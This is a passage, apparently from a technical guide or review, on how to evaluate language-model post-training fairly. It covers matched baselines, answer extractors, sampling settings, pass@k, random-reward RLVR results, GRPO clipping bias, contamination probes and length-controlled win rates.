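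Ablations take less compute on small models, but the results may not carry over to large ones. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared five methods that learn from stored data on school mathematics problems. SimPO, a variant of DPO, ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, while SFT fell from first to last. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Li presents a two-by-two comparison of model size and LoRA to show that size was responsible, but it has no result for fully trained 7-billion-parameter models, so it can't measure the interaction between size and LoRA. To guard against misleading small-scale results, the Beam team tests every change to the pretraining recipe on a series of increasingly large models, which shows whether its benefit grows or fades before the team commits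 to the largest run.

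## Giving the baseline the same prompts, sampling budget and tuning

A test score depends on the model, but also on the prompt, the sampling settings, the program that reads the answers and the exact version of the questions. A lab that has just trained a new model sets all of these up for that model, and may take the baseline's score from an older run or from someone else's paper. If the lab tested the new model in set-up A and the baseline in set-up B, and *s* stands for a score, the reported gain has two parts:

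$$s_A(\text{new}) - s_B(\text{base}) = \big[s_B(\text{new}) - s_B(\text{base})\big] + \big[s_A(\text{new}) - s_B(\text{new})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of training, measured in set-up B. The second is the change in the new model's score when only the set-up changes. Suppose the lab in the running example had tested its old pipeline in spring with a limit of 300 tokens per answer, and the new one in autumn with a limit of 2,000. Many of the old pipeline's answers would have been cut off mid-sentence when the judge saw them, and part of the 12-point gain would belong in the second bracket. The lab could fix this without new training by generating 805 new answers from the old pipeline with the 2,000-token limit.

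### Finding the answer in the text

When a question has a short answer, a program called an answer extractor usually finds it in the model's text and compares it with the answer key. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) used different extractors to score the same outputs from base models and their RLVR-trained versions. On one multiple-choice question, the base model Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the correct answer was B. The trained version also chose B, but put the letter in a LaTeX box, a common way to mark the final answer to a mathematics problem. An extractor that looks only in the box marks the first answer wrong and the second right. On 500 questions from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the measured gain from training is 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points with one that accepts an answer stated either in the box or in the text.

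Lyu repeated the comparison on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code but 4.0 with the more tolerant extractor, so 82% of the gain was a change of format. That share was 77% when language models read the answers and 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. On free-form mathematics problems, both models already boxed nearly all their answers, so extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe also showed almost no format gain.

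Lyu applied some of these extractors to benchmarks that their own repositories don't use them for, so 82% is not an estimate for published results. But the choice of extractor clearly matters, since on identical text the median gap between the highest and lowest gains from different extractors was 15 points. A lab that stores its outputs can check whether its gain depends on the extractor by running a second one over them, which needs no GPU.

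### Prompts, sampling settings and test versions

Giving both models the same prompt can be unfair to one of them. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, point out that a base model produces the most likely continuation of a question, which is not always a correct answer. Textbooks contain deliberate mistakes, so a base model may complete a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that instruction-tuned models lost accuracy without their chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. They note that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without a template. A lab can test both models with and without the template and report all four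 scores.

Sampling settings raise the same problem. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature from 0 to 1, a single model's accuracy on mathematics tests moved by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, moved it by up to 8 points. They recommend finding the best values for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. Published settings vary widely. The original evaluation of Open-RS, a family of small models trained with reinforcement learning, used a temperature of 0.6 and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The original evaluation of another model, Oat-Zero, used a temperature of 0 and a limit of 3,000 tokens.

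A tight output limit favors whichever model writes less. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports median output lengths on AIME 2024 of 16,363 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill) and 9,780 for DeepScaleR, which another team trained from it with reinforcement learning. A limit of 12,000 tokens would cut off more than half of R1-Distill's answers and fewer than half of DeepScaleR's. Shorter answers are a real advantage, but the score gap caused by the limit would look like a difference in mathematical ability.

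The test data can differ between runs too. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, found an extreme case in research on classifying papers in Cora, a citation network. One team's released code took each paper's text from one copy of the dataset and its label from another copy, which lists the papers in a different order. The labels in the two copies matched at only 18.4% of positions. A simple text classifier scored 29.1% with the mismatched files and 80.9% after Podstawski aligned them. The team had published text-only scores of about 29% and concluded that the network's structure was enough without the text. Podstawski could not establish whether the faulty code had produced those scores.

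### Matching the number of samples

Researchers often sample several answers per question, and they summarize them in different ways. Suppose a model gives 32 answers to one question, of which 12 are correct and 20 are all different wrong answers. The average accuracy of a single attempt, called avg@32, is 37.5%. Majority voting, or maj@32, scores only the most common answer and gives 100%. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. With *n* answers, *c* of them correct, the estimate is

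$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the *n* are all wrong. Here pass@8 is 98.8%. Avg@*k* estimates the same quantity as pass@1, and a larger *k* only makes the estimate steadier. Pass@*k*, by contrast, rises with *k*. A paper that reported pass@8 for the new model and pass@1 for the baseline would show a gain of 61 points on this question even if the two models were identical. Tu and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch as a recurring pattern in the RLVR literature.

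Comparing both models at the same *k* can also mislead if only one value is tested, because which model scores higher can depend on *k*. Suppose the trained model always solves half the questions on a test and never solves the rest, while the baseline has a 20% chance of solving any question with each sample. The trained model scores 50% at any *k*, while the baseline scores 20% at *k* = 1, 49% at *k* = 3 and 59% at *k* = 4. Plotting accuracy against *k* for both models shows where the baseline overtakes the trained model.

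On AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR led R1-Distill by 9.0 points at *k* = 1, 0.6 at *k* = 5 and 0.2 at *k* = 10. S1.1-7B, which its developers made by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, led its starting model by 5.7 points at *k* = 1, 10.9 at *k* = 5 and 13.5 at *k* = 10. DeepScaleR's benefit therefore nearly disappears for someone who can check ten answers instead of relying on one.

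Equal numbers of samples may still use different amounts of compute. At the median lengths above, five answers from DeepScaleR use about as many tokens as three from R1-Distill. A lab interested in compute use could also plot accuracy against tokens.

### Seven RL papers and a disputed baseline

In a 2025 review, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, several of which reported large gains from unusual rewards, such as random ones or the model's own confidence. The reviewers compared each paper's score for the model before training with the score in Qwen's official releases or in the standardized tests of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers the starting score was well below the outside figure, and in quite a few cases even the trained model scored below it. The reviewers concluded that better prompts, answer extraction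 and sampling settings could have produced the same improvements without training.

Some of Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompts, which include solved examples, and the papers may not have used such prompts. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding solved examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

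*Spurious Rewards* reported a disputed gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 28.8 points, from about 49% to about 78%. In the standardized tests, the same model scores 64.3% before training. Measured from that baseline, the gain is about 14 points, or half as large.

On the forum where the reviewers had posted these figures, a reader spot-checked them and objected that the 78% and the 64.3% came from different test set-ups. A better set-up might add 15 points to every model, in which case the trained model would score about 93% and the gain would still be 28.8 points. Settling the question would require scoring the model before and after training in the same set-up. The reviewers agreed that this would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

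They also cited two other papers that report a score of about 64% for the untrained model on MATH-500. The reader had found 49% believable because Qwen's own paper reports 55.4%, but that score is for the full MATH test. By the end of the exchange, the reader no longer thought the review refuted the seven papers, only that it suggested they gave too little evidence for their conclusions. That is the better reading, because the comparison doesn't show what effect training had.

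A uniform shift of 15 points looks unlikely, because it would put the trained model ten points above Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which scores 82.9% in the standardized tests. Where developers had released their trained models, Hochlehnert and colleagues could compare scores before and after training in a single set-up. From the same baseline of 64.3%, SimpleRL-Zoo reached 76.9% and Oat-Zero 79.4%. These gains of 12.6 and 15.1 points are substantial, but they come from different training runs and can't show how much *Spurious Rewards* would have gained in that set-up.

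### Reported scores beside standardized ones

Tu and colleagues retested seven released models with one family of prompts, one answer checker and an average over 32 answers per question. They compared 14 scores with the ones the models' developers had reported. Eight of them show the range:

| Model | Benchmark | Reported | Standardized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | AIME-24 | 46.70 | 30.94 | +15.76 |
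| Nemotron 1.5B v1 | Minerva | 47.98 | 39.27 | +8.71 |
| STILL-3 | AIME-24 | 39.33 | 31.46 | +7.87 |
| DeepScaleR | AIME-24 | 43.10 | 38.54 | +4.56 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME-24 | 50.00 | 51.56 | −1.56 |
| Nemotron 1.5B v1 | Olympiad | 60.22 | 64.56 | −4.34 |
| Polaris-7B | AMC-23 | 89.00 | 93.59 | −4.59 |
| Nemotron 1.5B v1 | AMC-23 | 79.29 | 85.70 | −6.41 |

In six of the 14 cases the standardized score was higher than the reported one, so developers' own set-ups do not always give their models higher scores. Over the six benchmarks for the Nemotron model, the reported scores average 60.14 and the standardized ones 60.17, although individual scores differ by up to 8.7 points. Tu and colleagues caution that some differences also reflect the choice of metric. For example, the developers of STILL-3 sampled five answers per question, while those of another model averaged across 64.

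The table shows how sensitive scores are to the test set-up, but it can't show what training achieved. It has two scores for each trained model and none for the model it started from, so its differences correspond to the second bracket of the equation above. The first bracket needs the starting model's score in the same set-up. Tu and colleagues report separately that R1-Distill, from which Open-RS3, STILL-3 and DeepScaleR all descend, scored 31.15 on AIME-24 in the standardized set-up. Training therefore changed Open-RS3's score by −0.21 points. Comparing Open-RS3's reported 46.70 with R1-Distill's standardized 31.15 would show an apparent gain of 15.55 points, all of it due to the change of set-up.

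DeepScaleR also scored lower than reported, but it still beat its starting model by 7.39 points. STILL-3 gained only 0.31. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured corresponding gains of 1.0 points for Open-RS3, 8.3 for DeepScaleR and 6.0 for STILL-3. Two careful evaluations thus produced similar gains for Open-RS3 and DeepScaleR but differed by almost 6 points on STILL-3. AIME-24 has only 30 questions, so chance can move a score by several points.

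### Three standards for tuning the baseline

A lab can rerun a test with better settings in a few hours, but it has to retrain a baseline that used a poor learning rate. Papers use at least three standards for tuning baselines, and which method wins can depend on the standard. They may use each method's published defaults, give every method the same settings, or give every method the same budget to search for good settings.

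Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, mix the first two. GAW-PO is a variant of DPO that weakens the penalty on tokens in a rejected answer when penalizing them would interfere with learning the preferred one. It averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.02 for DPO. The methods trained at different learning rates:

| Method | Learning rate | Source of the setting |
|---|---|---|
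| DPO, IPO, TIS-DPO, AAO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Shared default for the baselines |
| SimPO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Shared default, because the published rate failed |
| KTO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Maximum recommended by a software library |
| TI-DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Its developers' configuration |
| GAW-PO | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Default for the new method |

The model did not learn at SimPO's published learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, so the team doubled it. SimPO then reached 40.63, against 39.86 for the SFT model. The change was sensible, because at the published rate they would have compared GAW-PO with a baseline that had hardly moved from the SFT model, and SimPO would have looked useless. It is still unclear whether SimPO would have done better at an even higher rate, such as the one GAW-PO used.

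DPO trained at a fifth of GAW-PO's learning rate in that comparison, so the 0.97-point gain over DPO may partly come from the difference in learning rates. In a more informative second experiment, the team trained both methods at the same learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, with seven values of β. At the larger values, which hold the policy closer to the SFT model, the two methods behaved similarly. At the smallest, 0.002, DPO collapsed and GAW-PO averaged 47.82, higher than DPO's average at any of the seven values.

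Even so, equal values of β do not mean equally strong training. GAW-PO multiplies the penalty on each rejected token by a weight that averages 0.489. When the team gave every rejected token that average weight, the model scored 45.73 at β = 0.002. Much of the stability therefore comes from the milder penalty, and choosing which tokens to penalize less adds about 2 points. Some methods can't sensibly share a β at all. SimPO used 10 here and DPO used 0.1, because SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length.

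Giving each method the same number of tuning trials avoids having to decide which of their settings correspond. Podstawski gave each of four low-compute baselines 50 trials from a fixed range of settings and chose the best by accuracy on validation data, which are separate from the test data. One of the four, Correct & Smooth, refines a simple classifier's predictions using the links in the network. On 15 of 24 tasks, it beat the best published result from a method based on a language model or came within 3 points of it. But the published result was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where a statistical test was possible, so many of the gains remained against a fair baseline. An equal number of trials can still favor a method with few settings, since 50 trials cover the combinations of two settings much more thoroughly than those of five.

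In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tuned each baseline extensively within its recommended range and reported its best result, while their own method, RMiPO, adjusts one of its main settings automatically. Tuning mattered a great deal. At some values of β, DPO scored lower on the benchmark MT-Bench than the SFT model it had started from. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMiPO's length-controlled win rate was 49.1%, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 48.5% for SimPER, the strongest baseline. If they had compared RMiPO only with DPO, they would have reported a gain of 8.8 points instead of 0.6.

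The lab in the running example tried ten settings for L, so it should also try ten for DPO and judge them on prompts outside AlpacaEval. If this tuning raised the old pipeline's score from 30% to 33%, the gain would fall from 12 points to 9.

Tuning can't fix a baseline whose training code is wrong. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) examined methods that blend SFT with reinforcement learning instead of running one after the other. Papers on these methods had reported gains over SFT baselines, but some of those baselines were trained with software that had two bugs. To save memory, the software splits each batch into smaller pieces and should add up their gradients, which the optimizer uses to adjust the model. Because of one bug, only the first piece's gradients reached the optimizer in one common configuration.

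The other bug gave each piece's average loss equal weight, regardless of the piece's size. If one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the true average is 1.1, but the faulty code gives 1.5. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT baseline from 48.3 to 54.0. The new methods ran on different software without the first, more damaging bug, so that bug lowered only the baseline's score.

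Poor settings could weaken a baseline just as much. The paper on SRFT, a blended method, trained its SFT baseline at a tenth of the learning rate used in related papers. Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, which scored 48.3. With the other papers' settings it scored 53.8, cutting SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

With the bugs in the SFT stage fixed, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, while the best reported score for a blended method was 53.2. This 3.8-point lead is less certain than it looks, because it compares a new measurement with a published one. When the team reran LUFFY, another blended method, it scored 46.3 instead of the reported 50.1, a drop as large as the lead. The evidence that the old baselines were too weak is firmer, because the team measured the faulty and corrected versions side by side. Tuning the learning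 rate would not have exposed the bugs, since every trial would have contained them. As a check, the team trained the same baseline with independently written software, and it scored 53.8, almost the same as with the repaired code.

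## Testing whether the reward mattered or the base model already had the skill

A fair baseline can show that training raised a score, but not that the reward caused the increase. Reinforcement learning also gives the model practice with the test's prompt, teaches it to answer in one format and makes its likely answers more likely. These changes may raise the score, whatever the reward was, by bringing out a skill that the base model learned in pretraining but rarely used.

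To test whether the reward mattered, researchers can replace it with one that carries no information about which answers are good, keep the prompts, algorithm and number of steps the same, and measure how much of the gain remains. With preference data, they can randomly choose which answer in each pair to label as preferred. Suppose the SFT model in the running example wins 25% of comparisons, the policy trained with D and L wins 42%, and a policy trained with L on randomly relabelled D wins 29%. Then 4 of the 17 points gained don't require real preferences, and the other 13 do. A reward for length alone, discussed in the next section, is a similar control.

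### Random rewards on Qwen, Llama and OLMo

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and changed only the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1 or 0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 (a disputed figure, as the previous section explained). After 300 steps it had gained:

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
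|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains something in a LaTeX box | 13.8 |

The random reward produced 74% of the gain from the correct one, but that share depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the correct reward had already added 28.8 points and the random reward 15.6, or 54% as much. A lab that stops its random-reward run early may therefore overestimate how much the correct reward mattered.

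Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, and OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains without correct rewards also shrank on AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed the model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

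Part of Qwen's gain came from using code in more of its answers. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it also wrote out the supposed result. It got 60.9% of these answers right and 28.0% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. To test whether the code mattered, Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with a promise to use Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but it cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. When answers with code received no reward, the format reward no longer produced a gain, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the full explanation.

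With correct rewards, the model used code more often at first, then less as it improved at reasoning in ordinary language. Training with the two rewards thus led to fairly similar scores in partly different ways. Although 74% of the gain is available without correct rewards, this doesn't show that 74% of the gain in the correct-reward run came about in the same way.

### GRPO and answers that were already likely

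On average, a random reward should not push the model in any direction. GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, so with coin-toss rewards it penalizes right answers as often as it reinforces them. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clipping rule GRPO takes from PPO. With the usual setting, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20%, and stops penalizing it once its probability has fallen by 20%. So under random rewards, a token above the upper limit gets only penalties, and one below the lower limit gets only reinforcement.

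Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never enters the range where it gets only penalties. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. As a result, the model slowly drifts towards whatever it was already likely to write.

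Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced this drift without a language model, using a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options with the same average reward. REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient algorithm, showed no bias towards either option, while GRPO drifted towards the one that the starting policy already chose more often. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score stayed flat with RLoo and REBEL, two algorithms without clipping, but GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. A placebo run therefore needs to use the same algorithm as the run it checks and to be repeated with different seeds.

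The bandit has nothing to memorize and no format to learn, so it shows that the bias can arise from the algorithm alone. It is less clear whether the bias is large enough to explain the Qwen results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that the score often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because the rest of the update largely averages out under random rewards, while a small, steady bias accumulates. Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways and found no reliable improvement without it, though some runs did well by chance.

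Chen, Li and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If $n_c$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, a perfect reward gives the correct ones a total credit, measured relative to the group average, of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

and random rewards lose this same amount on average. With 8 correct answers out of 16, the expected loss is 4, and with 14 it is 1.75. But the stronger model loses less only because it had less credit to lose. At any level of accuracy, correct answers receive zero net credit on average. The formula may explain why training is steadier for strong models, since the loss also varies less, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

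### Better formatting

Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower with a chat template, which it had not seen in pretraining, and that much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards.

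Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, went further and replaced the training questions with random tokens. They started from a partly trained OLMo 2 model that solved 20.5% of synthetic arithmetic problems. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 random-reward runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Since the model could hardly have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, it probably became better at responding to the instruction.

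Formatting could account for much of the random-reward gain on Qwen, but it doesn't explain how the model learned so many of the answers.

### Memorized test questions

If test questions were in the pretraining data, the model may be recalling their answers. Outsiders usually can't search that data, but they can test the model's memory with a partial-prompt probe, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran as follows:

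1. Cut each test question after the first 80%, 60% or 40% of its text.
2. Give the model only this beginning, without a chat template, and let it continue with the most probable token each time.
3. Count how often the continuation matches the missing text exactly.
4. Check whether the continuation also contains the correct final answer.
5. Repeat the procedure on newer tests and with a model from another family.

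For example, Qwen2.5-7B saw only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". It completed the question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. When the models saw 60% of each question, they reproduced the rest exactly this often:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
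| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Tu and colleagues ran the probe again and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% of each question, correctly answered 58.0% of MATH-500 items and none from AIME 2025. These scores alone don't prove memorization, because the last fifth of a question sometimes adds little and AIME questions are harder. Exact reproduction of the missing text is much harder to explain without memorization. To check whether the model was simply good at guessing how questions end, Tu and colleagues also tested it on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. It completed 12.5% of those questions exactly, compared with 19.9% for a Llama model.

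A low score on the probe doesn't prove that a test is clean, since a model may have seen reworded versions of the questions. Researchers who have the training data should also search it. The lab in the running example owns D, so it can search it for the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and close variants.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues then tested random rewards on problems no model could have memorized. They generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it made at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesizes that such rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. But long decimal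 arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in difficulty as well as novelty, so the arithmetic experiment can't separate the effects of memory and skill.

### Random rewards on unseen but familiar tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, looked for tasks that a model had not memorized but could already do fairly well. They measured existing skill with pass@*k* and memorization with the partial-prompt probe. Operation and Puzzle below are two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test that showed no sign of contamination:

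| Model and task | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Puzzle | 0.8 | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Puzzle | 2.0 | 15.6 | 0.8 |

On Operation, random rewards produced about half the gain of correct rewards for both models, even though they made the Llama model worse at mathematics. On Puzzle, where both models started near zero, only correct rewards helped. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that random rewards work when the model is already good at the task, with or without contamination. They found a similar pattern for training on a single question and for learning only from wrong answers.

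In an exception to the rule, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the paper classes as unfamiliar to the model. A model's score before training is also a poor guide to what it can learn. Mao and colleagues describe two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the study's synthetic problems. After training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

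In another experiment, Mao and colleagues gave two OLMo 2 checkpoints the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from early in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The answers and rewards were identical, so the difference must come from the models. The problems were synthetic, so memorized test questions are an unlikely cause. Random rewards can also help an OLMo model, then, despite the flat results in *Spurious Rewards*.

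*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, calls the cause of these gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But the main explanations are compatible. Training that makes likely answers more likely will raise the score if those answers are usually right, whether the model memorized them or worked them out. A useless reward can therefore look useful on a clean test as well as a contaminated one.

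### Training on the test questions

A test can also be a poor guide to new skill because it resembles the training set too closely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measure this by deliberately training one model on the test questions and another on the usual training questions. If $P_{\text{test}}$ and $P_{\text{train}}$ are the two models' scores on the test, the Oracle Performance Gap is

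$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

With reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.00% on MATH after training on the test questions and 74.04% after training on the training questions, a relative gap of −0.05%. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap stayed between −0.8% and 1.1%. With SFT on worked solutions, the same model scored 64.2% on MATH after training on the test questions and 42.0% after training on the training questions, a relative gap of 34.6%. The SFT result needs caution because both scores are below the model's 68.8% before any training.

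Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalization under reinforcement learning. But the gap between the two trained models could also be small because reinforcement learning mainly brought out existing skills, which training on either set of questions could do. Contamination in pretraining is another possible explanation, since training on the test adds little if the base model has already memorized it. The researchers dismiss this concern because both trained models beat the untrained one, but random rewards can produce the same pattern on a contaminated test. Their similar results with a Llama model and on non-mathematical tasks are better evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation.

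Reporting scores by difficulty can also reveal gaps that averages hide. The team trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH. Their average scores were nearly identical, but the model trained on the hardest level led the others by much more on the hardest problems than on easy ones.

### A working rule for crediting the reward

Before crediting a reward with a gain, researchers should repeat the experiment on several families of base models, include a run with an uninformative reward, and use at least one fresh test. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends the first two. Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math count as one family, because the point is to vary what the model learned in pretraining. For the fresh test, Tu and colleagues recommend one whose questions the model can't complete even when shown most of their text.

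One placebo run is rarely enough. In one of Mao and colleagues' set-ups, the best of 16 random-reward runs gained 66.5 points, while the average gain was 4.5. The lab in the running example should therefore repeat both the real and the randomly relabelled runs with several seeds and on at least one other model family. It should score them on prompts written after the base models' training cutoff. If the real labels consistently beat the random ones on those prompts, the lab can attribute the difference to the preferences in D, though a judge's bias toward longer answers could still account for some of it.

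## Separating response length from response quality

In the running example, the policy trained on D with the old DPO loss wins 36% of comparisons, and the policy trained on D with L wins 42%. Suppose L also makes the answers longer. Before attributing the 6-point gain to better answers, the lab needs to know how much of it would have remained if the answers had stayed the same length.

Papers often report average lengths beside win rates to check whether length explains an improvement. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) does so for AttentionPO, a variant of DPO. Starting from an SFT model, AttentionPO won 49.7% of comparisons on Arena-Hard with an average of 1,157 tokens per answer, while SimPO won 47.0% with 796. The paper concludes that verbosity didn't cause the improvement, partly because the SFT model's answers were even longer, averaging 1,254 tokens.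 The SFT model won only 9.9%, so length is a poor explanation for AttentionPO's gain over it. But length could still explain the 2.7-point lead over SimPO, whose answers were 31% shorter.

To separate length from quality, researchers compare answers of similar length, use regression to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred at equal length, and train a model with a reward for length only.

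### Comparing answers within length bands

The lab can sort each policy's answers into short, medium and long ones and calculate a win rate for each band:

| | Short | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D alone: share of answers | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| D alone: win rate | 28% | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| D and L: share of answers | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| D and L: win rate | 29.6% | 41.6% | 51.6% | 42% |

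L raises the win rate by 1.6 points in every band. It also moves a fifth of the answers from the short band to the long one, where both policies win more often. To find the effect of that move, the lab combines the old win rates with the new shares:

$$0.3\times 28 + 0.3\times 40 + 0.4\times 50 = 40.4$$

The shift in length therefore accounts for 4.4 of the 6 points, and 1.6 remain at equal length. In general, if $s_b$ is the share of answers in band $b$ and $w_b$ the win rate there, with primes for the new policy, the gain splits into

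$$w'-w=\sum_b (s'_b-s_b)\,w_b+\sum_b s'_b\,(w'_b-w_b)$$

The split is unambiguous only because L helps equally in every band. If L had instead left the short and medium win rates at 28% and 40% and raised the long one to 54%, the overall win rate would still be 42%. But the equal-length part would be 1.6 points with the new shares and 0.8 with the old ones, because L's benefit would depend on how many answers are long. In that case, a lab should report both figures.

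The mix of prompts in each length band can also differ between the two policies. If L lengthens mainly the answers to writing prompts, and both policies are good at writing, those easy wins move from the short band to the long one. The win rates in both bands then change even if the judge ignores length. The lab can guard against this by comparing the two policies on the same prompts and keeping only those where their answers have similar lengths, although these prompts may not be representative.

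Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied the band method to reward-model scores instead of win rates. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT has open-ended questions with human preferences, Stack has technical questions with preferences based on upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences. They sorted the answers of the SFT and PPO models into bands 20 tokens wide and defined the non-length reward gain (NRG) as the average increase in reward within a band, weighted by the number of answers in it:

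$$\text{NRG}=\sum_b \frac{n_b^{\text{SFT}}+n_b^{\text{PPO}}}{N}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\big)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of a model's answers in band $b$, $N$ is the total for both models, and $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in the band.

| Dataset | Average tokens, SFT to PPO | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
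| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
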